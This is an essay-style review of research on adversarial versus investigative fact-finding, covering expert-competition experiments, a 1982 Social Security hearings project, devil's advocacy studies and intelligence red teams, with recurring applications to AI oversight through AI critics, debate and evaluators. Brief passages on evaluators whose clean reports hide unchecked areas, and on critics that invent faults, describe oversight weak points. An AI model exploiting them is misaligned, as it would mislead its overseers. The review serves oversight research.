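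In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, students did better when both experts gave the same true answer, which made a correct choice 37 percentage points more likely. Once the analysis separated out those cases, plain competition had no reliable benefit. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that competition alone brings out enough truth to improve decisions. The students apparently assumed that rivals who agree must be right, and in plain competition the experts agreed on a false answer only twice. That assumption is riskier with two copies of an AI model. Unlike the experts, who had seen the answer, the copies may agree because they share a blind spot.

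The fines worked surprisingly well. A $1 fine did nearly as much good as a $15 fine, even though an expert could earn up to about $5.50 by misleading everyone and lying often remained profitable. But these experts knew when they were lying. Competition with penalties is a remedy for deceit, and much of the distortion that comes from taking a side is sincere. A fine for lying wouldn't obviously have changed the risk scores in Murrie's experiment or the predictions of Spamann's students, because the people who wrote them presumably believed them.

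Exchanging reasons, the condition closest to an AI debate, helped in a different way. The expert with an interest in wrong answers always lied and the other always told the truth, but the students became much better at telling who was right. Maths problems suit this well because a good reason can show the student how to check the answer. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to study who benefits. When the experts exchanged reasons, students with weaker maths scores caught up with the stronger ones, which they had not done under plain competition. But students still did worse on hard problems, where a judge most needs help, than on easy ones.

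### What the judge can check

Because advocates distort what they say and investigators distort what they look for, the better choice depends on which of these errors the judge can detect. People are not good at detecting advocates' distortions without help. Engel reports that even experts are poor at telling when a witness is lying, and that judges in one experiment did not respond to differences in the validity and reliability of expert testimony. Cross-examination, the usual safeguard, does little to protect courts from mistaken eyewitnesses. The students with the maths problems did well because the experimenters gave them something in addition to the two rival claims.

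In the payment code example, a critic may exaggerate the danger of a double charge, but the judge can check by running the retry function. The judge has no such test for a claim that the design is fragile. A single evaluator may decide early that the risk lies in the currency conversion and never open the retry function. Unless the judge could see a record of the functions it had examined, its clean report would look the same as one from an evaluator that had checked everything.

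In AI oversight, a critic should do better than a single evaluator when the judge can test the critic's claims. When the judge can't test them but can see where an evaluator has looked, the single evaluator should do at least as well.

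## Adding a government advocate to disability hearings

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments with invented cases. In 1982, the US Social Security Administration tried adding a government advocate to oppose claimants in real disability hearings, which until then a judge had run alone.

### One judge with three jobs

A state agency first decides a claim for disability benefits by reading the medical records, without meeting the claimant. A claimant who disagrees can usually ask the agency to look again, and can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who decides cases within a federal agency. The judge considers the claim from the beginning. The claimant may bring a lawyer or another representative, and the judge may call medical and vocational experts, but nobody appears for the government. The judge has to develop the arguments for and against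 the claim, and CCD's *The Social Security Disability Appeals Process* (2014), a fact sheet from a coalition of disability groups, quotes the Supreme Court's description of these hearings as "inquisitorial".

Lawyers say such a judge wears three hats, because the judge looks after both the claimant's case and the government's, then decides between them. Bloch (1981), in *Representation and Advocacy at Non-Adversary Hearings*, thought many judges were not advocating properly. In the 1979 fiscal year, judges reversed 57% of the disability insurance decisions that came to a hearing, and federal courts sent back more than 40% of the cases that reached them. Bloch blamed most of these reversals and returned cases on incomplete evidence. Judges were also rushed. *Salling v. Bowen* (1986), the ruling that stopped the experiment, quotes one who was closing about 41 cases a month and had to "settle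 for good enough".

Thibaut and Walker's *Procedural Justice* had already recommended adversarial hearings for disputed federal disability benefits, according to Diamond and Zeisel, who thought it a strain to base public policy on research with college students. The recommendation also fits poorly with the theory Thibaut and Walker published in 1978, which gave questions of truth to a neutral investigator. Whether someone can work is largely a question of fact, and the benefits programme is designed on the assumption that the claimant and the government both want the right answer.

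### Five offices and no control group

The Social Security Administration's own reasons were more practical, since it had a growing backlog and its judges decided similar cases differently. It proposed the experiment in January 1980, withdrew it that July after public hearings, and revived it two years later. The agency said in advance that it wanted to know whether a government representative would improve "the quality and timeliness of hearing decisions". The Representation Project began in October 1982 at hearing offices in Baltimore, Maryland; Brentwood, Missouri; Columbia, South Carolina; Kingsport, Tennessee; and Pasadena, California. The Brentwood office left the project a year later.

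*Developing a Full and Fair Evidentiary Record in a Nonadversary Setting* (Bloch, Lubbers and Verkuil, 2003) describes the role of the government's representative. The role combined investigating claims with opposing them. The representative received the file before the judge did and asked doctors for missing records. If the evidence clearly supported the claim, the representative could recommend paying it without a hearing. Otherwise the case went to the judge. The representative attended the hearing only if the claimant had a representative too, and could then do everything a party to a case can do. After an award, the government's representative could also suggest that the Appeals Council, the agency's internal review body, review the decision, but the rules barred any argument there.

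The project included every disability case in the participating offices, and neither cases nor offices were randomly assigned to it. That left only rough comparisons between claimants with and without representatives, between an office's results before and after October 1982, or between the project offices and the rest of the country.

### What the agency counted

The agency's interim report, from June 1986, covered 15,552 cases that ended by September 1985. Bloch and colleagues give its main figures for the two kinds of claimant:

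| | Claimant had a representative, and so did the government | Claimant had no representative, and neither did the government |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of hearing | 53 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Claimant won, fully or partly | 57.6% of decisions | 49% of decisions |
| The same, counting dismissed cases as losses | 51.9% | 38.5% |

Represented claimants won more often even though they faced an opponent. But the claimants in the left column differed from the others in at least three ways. They had help, faced opposition, and may have had stronger cases to begin with, because lawyers choose whom to represent. The table therefore can't show how the opponent affected the result or how many of the extra 14 minutes the opponent used.

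The government's representatives made much of their contribution before the hearing. They gathered evidence in 60.7% of cases, while the judges did so in 2%. They also recommended full payment without a hearing in 7% of cases, and the judges nearly always agreed. They submitted evidence at only 2.6% of the hearings they attended, compared with 80% for the claimants' representatives.

The average case took 178 days, and the representatives accounted for only 12 of them. Bloch and colleagues could not identify any overall time savings. They also report no figures that show whether decisions were correct. Checking that would have required someone independent to decide a sample of the cases again.

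The Appeals Council was the nearest thing to a check. The government's representatives referred 10.2% of awards to it, and it agreed to review almost half of those. Claimants asked for review of 72.3% of refusals, and it granted 6.7% of their requests. The Council therefore reviewed about 5% of both awards and refusals. Either the representatives were much more selective than the claimants, or the Council was more willing to listen to the government.

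### Why a court stopped the project

Seven claimants sued in November 1982, one month after the project began. Glen Williams, a federal judge in Virginia, let the project continue while he collected evidence, then ordered the agency to stop it in August 1986.

Williams found that the representatives were "almost totally adversative", although the agency had said they would not be. The administrative law judge was responsible for developing the evidence but could not do so before the hearing, because the representatives held the file until then. According to the claimants' lawyers, the representatives left weak claims alone but sought new medical examinations when a claim was strong. Some broke the project's rules by sending written arguments to the Appeals Council or arguing cases in federal court. Williams concluded that the project violated the constitutional right to due process and the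 Social Security Act, under which the hearings were meant to be non-adversarial. He also thought that its real purpose was to control judges who awarded benefits too often.

His evidence of delay came mainly from Kingsport. The office closed 1,589 cases in the first ten months of 1982 and 1,570 in the same months of 1983, while the number of hearings fell from 1,346 to 1,242. Its rank for average processing time fell from 13th of the region's 24 offices to 22nd. But the rise he cited in the share of cases more than 180 days old had happened by May 1982, five months before the project started.

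The project's acting director, Joy Loving, had told her superiors in 1983 that the data could not show an effect either way. The offices were receiving more cases, more of them concerned people already on benefits, and the agency had issued new rulings and installed new equipment. The project had also hired some of its representatives from the staff who wrote the judges' decisions. In April 1983, Kingsport had 127 decisions waiting to be typed, compared with a regional average of 71. Some of the delay may therefore have come from the loss of those writers rather than from the representatives' adversarial role.

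The figures on awards were even weaker. Williams described a "drastic reduction" in favourable decisions at Kingsport, but the rate he gave, 54.9%, covered a period that began two years before the project. Elsewhere in the ruling, he said the results did not show any reduction in benefits granted.

Williams's individual cases are harder to dismiss. In June 1983, an administrative law judge awarded benefits to a claimant with severe heart disease. A representative referred the award to the Appeals Council, which sent it back for another hearing. The claimant died of heart failure before that hearing, and the representative then recommended an award. In 1985, another representative objected to Marceleen Scott's award because the judge had not obtained an updated opinion from a doctor designated by the agency. The objection may have been correct under the agency's rules, but Scott won again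 four months later. Williams chose these examples, so they don't show how often a referral corrected a mistake. By January 1985, Kingsport's representatives had referred 130 awards, and the Council had sent back 21 and reversed 16.

The agency appealed but ended the project before the appeal was heard, and it never produced a final report. In June 1987, the same court dismissed the case as moot on a higher court's instructions (*Salling v. Secretary, Department of Health and Human Services*, 1987).

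### A helper instead of an opponent

Bloch and colleagues thought Williams had gone too far. He treated every award made before the project as correct, so he counted a representative who recommended fewer awards as someone who opposed deserving claimants. They also found little sign in the interim report that the representatives were especially aggressive. Across all the offices, the representatives asked the claimants' own doctors for information in 47% of cases and requested examinations by other doctors in only 11.5%. Williams had said they failed to ask the claimants' doctors 90% of the time. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Kingsport was very different from the other offices.

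Even so, Bloch and colleagues did not want to revive the project. They asked judges, officials and claimants' lawyers what a government representative would add, and nearly all of them said better evidence, gathered earlier. Few wanted an advocate for the government. Most of the work is obtaining medical and employment records and noticing what is missing, and Bloch and colleagues saw no reason why a contest between two sides would improve it.

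Bloch and colleagues proposed a "Counselor" who would build the file together with the claimant, the state agency and the judge. The Counselor would not have to be a lawyer, would work on every case, including those of claimants without a representative, and could recommend paying a clear claim at once. The judge would normally close the file after the hearing. A government advocate who opposed the claimant would also cost more, because claimants who beat the government in an adversarial hearing can often recover their legal fees from it. Bloch and colleagues put this cost at $100 million a year, but their figures, 200,000 awards of $5,000 each, come to $1 billion.

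There is still a case for an opponent. *Introducing Nonadversarial Government Representatives to Improve the Record for Decision*, the report on which Bloch and colleagues based their article, quotes an argument from the Social Security Advisory Board. Many judges had told the board that they sometimes cross-examined claimants less thoroughly than they thought necessary, because tougher questioning might make them look biased on appeal. A Counselor who only collects records would not solve that problem. Engel, Glendening and Wolfe, in *Social Security*, later proposed making the agency a party to every hearing, with a representative who argues for "the correct result" and can settle some cases early.

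Both proposals depend on the representative not trying too hard to win. The 1982 rules called for the same restraint, and Williams thought the representatives had ignored it. Bloch and colleagues admitted that calling someone non-adversarial doesn't make them so, but they still thought the agency could introduce Counselors without an experiment. Their proposal therefore has less evidence behind it than the project they criticised.

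### A representative from the first day

There is better evidence about advocates for claimants than about advocates for the government. In *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023) studied claimants who had a representative from the start. At that stage, a state examiner decides the claim on paper and nobody opposes it. The claimant's representative is therefore the only advocate in a judge-led process, the arrangement that shifted the evidence by about ten percentage points in the North Carolina laboratory.

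Representatives choose their clients, so simply comparing claimants with and without one would be misleading. Hoynes and colleagues instead used a change in the market for representatives. Judges had begun to award benefits less often, which hurt law firms that earned their fees at hearings, and some of those firms sought clients at the first stage. A claimant's chance of having a representative therefore depended partly on such firms' share of local hearing business in the month before the claim. That share should have little to do with how disabled the claimant was.

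Having a representative raised the chance of an award at the first stage by 23 percentage points, from an average of 32%. It reduced the chance of an appeal to a judge by 45 points and shortened the whole process by 316 days. But it did not detectably change the share of claimants who eventually received benefits. The representatives mostly got earlier awards for people who would otherwise have won on appeal. These estimates apply only to claimants for whom having a representative depended on the local market.

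If the final decisions were generally right, these representatives made the first decisions more accurate, even though they worked for only one side. This is probably because the examiner could check what they said. Nearly all the extra awards went to people with conditions on the agency's list of impairments that qualify automatically, and a representative can point to the medical record that matches an entry on the list. Representatives made little difference for claimants with back pain, which rarely meets the list's criteria.

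### Opponents and assistants for an AI evaluator

The disability hearings suggest that adding an opponent to a working investigation can slow it and change its tone without measurably improving accuracy, although the original investigation was not working especially well. The evidence from the Representation Project is strongest for the change in tone. The project probably caused some delay, but not necessarily because of the opposition, and nobody measured accuracy well enough to rule out an improvement.

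An evaluator who already investigates properly should therefore gain more from an AI assistant that finds missing evidence than from an AI critic that disputes the evidence the evaluator has. If the evaluator of the payment code has not seen the bank's log of duplicate charges, a model that fetches the log should help whether or not it argues for rejecting the code. A critic that only disputes how the evaluator reads the log will use more computation and may raise objections that are correct but don't change the answer, like the one to Scott's award. Researchers could test this on code with known faults by giving some evaluators an assistant and others a critic, with the same tools and amount of computation.

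## Devil's advocates in decision-making groups

The Social Security Administration appointed people to oppose claims that might well be sound. Many organisations likewise appoint people to argue against their own plans. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and sincerely believed it. The Church heard his argument and decided that it was irrelevant.

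Management researchers have tested whether an appointed opponent improves a group's decisions. Psychologists have tested whether a sincere opponent, like Hitchens, does it better.

### Four ways to settle on a plan

Suppose a team is deciding whether to release new payment code. Under the expert approach, a senior engineer recommends releasing it, and the team bases its decision on the engineer's analysis. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* calls this the traditional way to make strategic decisions. In a consensus discussion, the team talks until everyone can accept a decision, and nobody is assigned to disagree. In devil's advocacy, one member attacks the engineer's plan but doesn't have to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, someone argues for a complete counter-plan based on opposite assumptions, such as keeping the old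 system and repairing it piece by piece. An AI critic resembles a devil's advocate, while a debate between two answers is closer to dialectical inquiry.

Mason introduced dialectical inquiry to management research in a 1969 study, and for years its supporters argued with supporters of devil's advocacy about which was better. In a 1980 experiment, Cosier and Schwenk asked 96 business students to predict a company's price/earnings ratio from three accounting figures. Some students received only an expert's plan, some received a plan and a counter-plan (dialectical inquiry), and some received a plan and a written critique of it (devil's advocacy). Cosier and Schwenk thought that two contradictory plans tempt people to pick one, whereas a critique makes them examine the plan's assumptions. In a 1982 experiment by Schwenk, students who read a critique, with or without a counter-plan, did better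 than students who read only the expert's plan or a plan and a counter-plan.

Critics of these experiments objected that reading two written proposals is not dialectical inquiry, because nobody argues. This is a fair objection to the comparison between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. But a person working alone who reads a plan and then a critique is in much the same position as a judge who reads code and then an AI critic's report, so these experiments are closer to AI oversight than the more interactive ones that followed.

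Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled the experiments and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies, finding neither method superior to the other. Later researchers cite Schwenk's second meta-analysis (1990) as evidence that both methods improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, compared groups that met in person or by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups that used dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.

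Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies since Mason's and found that the experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies of real organisations support dialectical inquiry. Unlike the experiments, the field studies involved managers with real authority. But a company that debates a counter-plan can't easily show what it would have decided without one, so the experiments are better evidence of cause and effect. The experiments still call for some caution, because Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, argued that biases in the tasks had affected earlier results.

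### Better plans, less willing groups

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students analyse a business case by dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Judges who taught and researched management rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups scored higher than the consensus groups on both ratings, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decisions.

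Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied middle managers who worked on strategic planning. The conflict groups again made better decisions than the consensus groups. Their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but they accepted the decision less. This time the two conflict methods did equally well. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time and their members reacted more favourably, so some of the dislike may fade.

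A group might do well only because it has one very good member. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, checked this by comparing each group's work with that of its individual members. Groups using either conflict method made better recommendations than their best member did, which makes it less likely that they just deferred to that person. The consensus groups did not significantly outperform even their average member.

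The weakness of these studies is their scoring. A business case has no correct answer, and a judge who likes clearly stated assumptions will reward a group that had to defend its assumptions, whether or not its plan would have made money. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, objected to these subjective ratings and repeated the 1986 experiment with a computerised business game. They divided sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers among the three methods and a control condition. The groups that used dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and on research and development than the others. Chanin and Simko counted this as better long-term planning, but higher spending can also be a mistake, and spending was their only measure of the decisions. The results would be unreliable anyway, with only two groups of managers per method.

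They also found that participants liked both conflict methods better than consensus, the opposite of the usual result, and seemed to find the structured debate exhilarating. But Fjermestad (2006), in *The role of structured conflict and consensus approaches*, found that members of online consensus groups accepted their decisions more readily than members of groups that used dialectical inquiry. So structured conflict often reduces acceptance, but not always. In the courtroom experiments, by contrast, people liked having a second lawyer. The difference may be that members of a planning group have to watch someone attack their own plan.

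A critique is probably also harder to use than a counter-plan. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave a planning task to 25 groups, whose members had scored either high or low on cognitive complexity (roughly, how many distinctions and viewpoints a person uses in thinking). Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. Low-scoring groups with a devil's advocate made worse recommendations than all the other groups. A critique leaves people to work out what to do about it, and a weak judge with an AI critic may have the same trouble.

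### The best pilot, hidden among three others

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used a task that did have a correct answer. In a hidden profile, each group member has different pieces of the evidence, and the best choice becomes clear only when the members combine them. In this task, three students had to choose an airline's long-haul pilot from four candidates.

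Candidate C had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the other three had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student had only six facts about each candidate. All three students knew C's three weaknesses and one of C's strengths, and the experimenters divided the other six strengths among them, two each. All three also knew each rival's four strengths, and the experimenters divided that rival's six weaknesses among them in the same way. Each student therefore saw three strengths and three weaknesses for C, but four strengths and two weaknesses for each rival.

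The experimenters asked the students which candidate they preferred and then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Another set of groups had all the facts from the start.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 62% |
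| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped groups even when no member of the group was right. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members announced their preferences and picked the favourite without mentioning any facts.

The jump to 62% is harder to interpret because the experimenters couldn't randomly choose who would prefer C, and a student who preferred C despite an unhelpful set of facts may have been unusually good at the task. The first experiment of this kind, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. In that experiment, 12% of the groups designed to disagree found the best answer, compared with 24% of those designed to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement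 through the facts they handed out, which did not work very well.

The students in the pilot experiment held their views sincerely, whereas Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested an assigned devil's advocate on the same sort of problem. Groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they had more personal friction. This is better evidence for assigned criticism than the business cases, because the problem had a superior solution and the groups did not have to impress a panel of judges. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the best solution is more thoroughly hidden.

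The pilot task suggests why it might. A student told to attack Candidate A has a reason to mention the two weaknesses of A that nobody else knows. If the other students also mention the weaknesses only they know, A ends up with four strengths and six weaknesses. But B and D still appear to have four strengths and two weaknesses, so the group may move to B. For the group to choose C, somebody has to attack all three rivals or argue for C. Similarly, an AI critic can stop a bad code change without bringing anyone closer to a good one.

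### The same words, with and without an assignment

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that people respond to an assigned objection as they do to a real one. According to Spirituality & Health, Nemeth and three graduate students tested this in 1998. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, in steps of $75,000. Everyone privately favoured less than $150,000.

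The messages each participant read actually came from a program. Two of the three supposed other group members always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in some groups, but argued for high compensation in others. The dissenter's arguments were identical whether participants believed they were an honest opinion or believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who thought the dissent was honest had considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their own position.

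Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether the advocate's real opinion matters. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member, who worked for the experimenters, typed objections from a script. In the authentic dissent condition, this person seemed to be an ordinary member who disagreed. In the other three, the experimenter openly asked the person to play devil's advocate, and the group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know the advocate's view. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. They produced more and better solutions after authentic dissent than after any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy, which did not differ from one another.

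The "authentic" dissenter read from the same script as the advocates, so the difference must have come from what listeners believed about why the person was speaking, not from sincerity itself. Because the script never changed, the experiment excluded the main thing a devil's advocate might contribute, an argument that nobody would otherwise have made. Schweiger's groups, by contrast, had to come up with their own criticism, and Waddell's could bring out facts that other members lacked. Nemeth's results therefore don't contradict the finding that assigned criticism is better than none. Both of Nemeth's studies mainly compared assigned with authentic dissent, and neither measured whether anyone reached a correct answer.

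*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), according to its Göttingen record, compared devil's advocacy with real disagreement. The 201 participants, employees and managers from various organisations, worked in groups of three. In some groups all three favoured the same alternative, while others contained a majority and a minority. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favourite, and real disagreement prevented this more effectively than an assigned advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation. Presumably a colleague who really disagrees makes people less sure of themselves, so they keep looking for information.

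Real dissent can also cause problems in an organisation. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found that disagreement among top managers about strategy harms their relationships and disrupts the exchange of information that it is supposed to encourage. *Conflict in intensive care units* reports that earlier meta-analyses found only a weak overall link between disagreement about a task and a team's performance. The link was stronger for the quality of a particular decision, especially when the disagreement did not turn personal. AI models have no working relationships to damage, so this objection to dissent is much weaker for them.

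### What an objection is worth when the critic always objects

An assigned objection deserves less weight than a voluntary one because the critic would have objected anyway. Suppose that ten of a hundred code changes are faulty, and a colleague who speaks up only when worried objects to eight of the faulty ones and nine of the ninety sound ones. Eight of those seventeen objections are justified, so an objection from this colleague raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 47%. A critic with orders to object will object to all hundred changes, so the objection alone leaves the chance at 10%, and only its content can raise it.

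Nemeth's participants seem to have discounted what the advocate said as well. A simple count of opinions can't explain the case in which everyone knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, because that opinion should have counted as much as an authentic dissenter's. Nemeth suggests that people respond to the courage of someone who objects without being asked, and that they don't engage with a role-player because they can't change a role-player's mind. They may then spend their effort defending their own view. This explanation is plausible, but Nemeth thought of it after seeing the results, and the experiments did not test it separately.

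If this is right, an AI critic has a permanent handicap, because it is always assigned to criticize and the judge usually knows that. A company could reduce the handicap by first asking several models for a verdict, without telling any of them to object. If one rejects the payment code, the judge can read that model's reasons. This is closer to how the experimenters formed the pilot committees. However, copies of one model may rarely disagree.

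In other ways, a machine suits the role better than a person. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarises research showing that human devil's advocates often argue weakly for things they don't believe, and that their colleagues may come to dislike them. It also cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues added a language model as devil's advocate to groups predicting risks. The model improved decisions under some conditions and led the groups to examine the information more carefully.

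A single evaluator may get some of the same benefit without an opponent. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth described a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital as the closest substitute for a real dissenter. After the firm decides to buy a stock, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and must then answer questions about it. The review of intensive care mentions that doctors diagnosed tricky cases more accurately when prompted to weigh alternatives. Both methods involve detailed work on the case itself, as good criticism does. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation on intelligence analysis, found moderate to strong evidence in favour of devil's advocacy, but also that weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than searching for evidence against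 a view.

An AI critic's main advantage over Nemeth's devil's advocates is that a judge can often check what it reports. Nobody can look up the correct compensation for pain and suffering, so participants who distrusted the speaker had little else to base their judgment on. A judge who distrusts an AI critic can still run the code to test a reported fault, even if the critic invents faults because it was told to find some.

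The prediction for AI critics is that assigned criticism will be better than no criticism, but that most of its value will come from specific objections the judge can check. Researchers could test this by showing judges the same objections and telling only half the judges that the critic was instructed to object. Knowing this should affect their judgments a good deal when the critic calls a design fragile, but very little when it identifies the line of code that charges the customer twice.

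## Red teams in intelligence and in AI testing

A devil's advocate usually argues in the group's own meeting, using what its members already know. A red team has its own staff and time, has access to the thing it attacks, and can often choose where to attack. A devil's advocate would argue against releasing the payment code at the release meeting, while a red team might spend two weeks with a working copy of the payment system, trying anything its members thought could break it.

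A red team may succeed because of its opposing role or simply because it had two extra weeks. Two well-known cases from intelligence work don't let us tell these causes apart, but later evidence gives some idea of whether the red teams were right.

### Team B and Soviet missiles

American intelligence agencies regularly wrote a joint forecast of Soviet nuclear forces, called a National Intelligence Estimate. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought these forecasts were too low. The board had some grounds for this, since the 1964 estimate predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970 and the actual number was 1,371, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The board wanted outsiders to study the agencies' secret data and see whether it supported different conclusions.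 William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes three outside teams. Two examined technical questions. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", examined Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it and worked with several generals, the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze and the young Paul Wolfowitz, among others. The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) show that the members agreed on the first day to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the existing estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions. They had about six weeks to write a draft, and most of them could spare only a few days a week.

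Team B concluded that the Soviet Union meant to overtake the United States in nuclear arms and was building forces that could fight and win a nuclear war. It also argued that the agencies' analysts wrongly explained Soviet weapons with American ideas about deterrence, and looked at each weapon separately when they should have considered the whole build-up.

The Senate committee thought the choice of members had "predetermined" the result, because they all came from one end of the range of opinion. The agencies had also sent fairly junior analysts to argue with famous opponents. The committee preferred the two technical teams, which had exchanged criticism with the agencies' analysts and, in its view, made a constructive contribution. Senator Daniel Moynihan disagreed about the membership, arguing that a team meant to challenge an estimate needs people who doubt it. Senator Malcolm Wallop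 objected that the committee had declined to say whose forecast was correct. He said nobody can judge the quality of a forecast without asking whether it was correct.

Wallop was right about the method, but later evidence went against the side he favoured. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to show that American estimates had substantially exaggerated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union could not have carried out a successful first strike and probably never tried to acquire the means. Former Soviet officials gave a similar account in interviews published in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Military leaders believed they had to avoid nuclear war at all costs, and a 1968 Defence Ministry study had found that the Soviet Union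 would lose such a war even if it struck first.

The technical teams were more courteous but seem to have erred in the same direction. Roland Herbst, speaking for the missile team in September 1976, said that Soviet guidance instruments were better than officially estimated, although no data existed on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles. A speaker on air defence thought the Soviets could probably stop all but 10 to 15% of attacking bombers. The Los Angeles Times (1993) quotes a later finding by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, that the United States had overestimated Soviet air defences. The newspaper also reports that Team B treated its failure to find a new kind of Soviet anti-submarine system as evidence that one might exist.

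Some of Team B's criticism of methods has lasted better. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), an introduction to excerpts from the Team B report, argues that several of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments. Team B also sensibly proposed attaching to each major estimate a review of how earlier estimates had turned out, written by analysts who had not produced them. Such reviews would have tested Team B's own work as well.

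Team B made mistakes even though its members could see everything the agencies had, because the data did not show what Soviet leaders intended and the board had picked people whose answer it could guess. Their agreement that the threat was greater was therefore weak evidence, and only their specific arguments deserved much weight. Moynihan's defence of the selection is reasonable for a team that looks for weak points, but not for one whose conclusion is supposed to count as a second opinion.

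### Warnings in September 2023

Israel's case is almost the reverse, since the red team was closer to the truth but failed to persuade the decision-makers. After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the Agranat Commission investigated why Israeli intelligence had not expected it. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that on the commission's recommendation, the military set up a devil's-advocate unit to examine competing explanations of the evidence. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Because it has permanent staff and can choose which assessments to question, it is closer to a red team than to the devil's advocates in the laboratory.

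Colby tried to create something similar in the United States after the same war. According to *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, his proposal was never implemented, but it influenced later efforts such as the Red Cell, which the Director of Central Intelligence created after the September 11 attacks.

By 2023 the Israeli unit had only a handful of staff. In the three weeks before the October 7 attack, the unit's head warned four times that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 television report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were written assessments sent to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. The Cipher Brief says senior officials held on to their existing view of Hamas and would not treat signs of change as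 early warnings.

A warning that a confrontation could come soon is much less specific than a warning of the attack that happened, so it does not by itself show that the unit worked and its readers failed. A fair assessment would also need to count the unit's earlier false alarms, because a unit whose job is to disagree will sometimes be right, as its readers know.

The laboratory studies of assigned dissent suggest that the officials may have discounted the warnings because they came from an official contrarian. That can't be the whole explanation, because a sincere dissenter's warnings were also discounted. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email from about the same time in which a sergeant in Israeli military intelligence told senior officers that the Hamas plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds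 imaginary to me."

Even when a warning reaches the right people, they don't have to answer it. A company could require a written reply to each of the red team's findings, with a test result where possible, before releasing the payment code. The replies might still be poor, but ignoring a finding would at least take some effort.

### Few tests in working agencies

Intelligence agencies now teach devil's advocacy and red teaming as "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures for questioning a judgement. The dissertation that found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. It found similar support for brainstorming and for the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. Other reviewers dispute the finding on competing hypotheses. Red teaming was not among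 the three techniques that the dissertation found support for.

Experiments like Schweiger's and Waddell's used short group exercises, so they provide little information about a separate team with weeks to work and its own access to the evidence.

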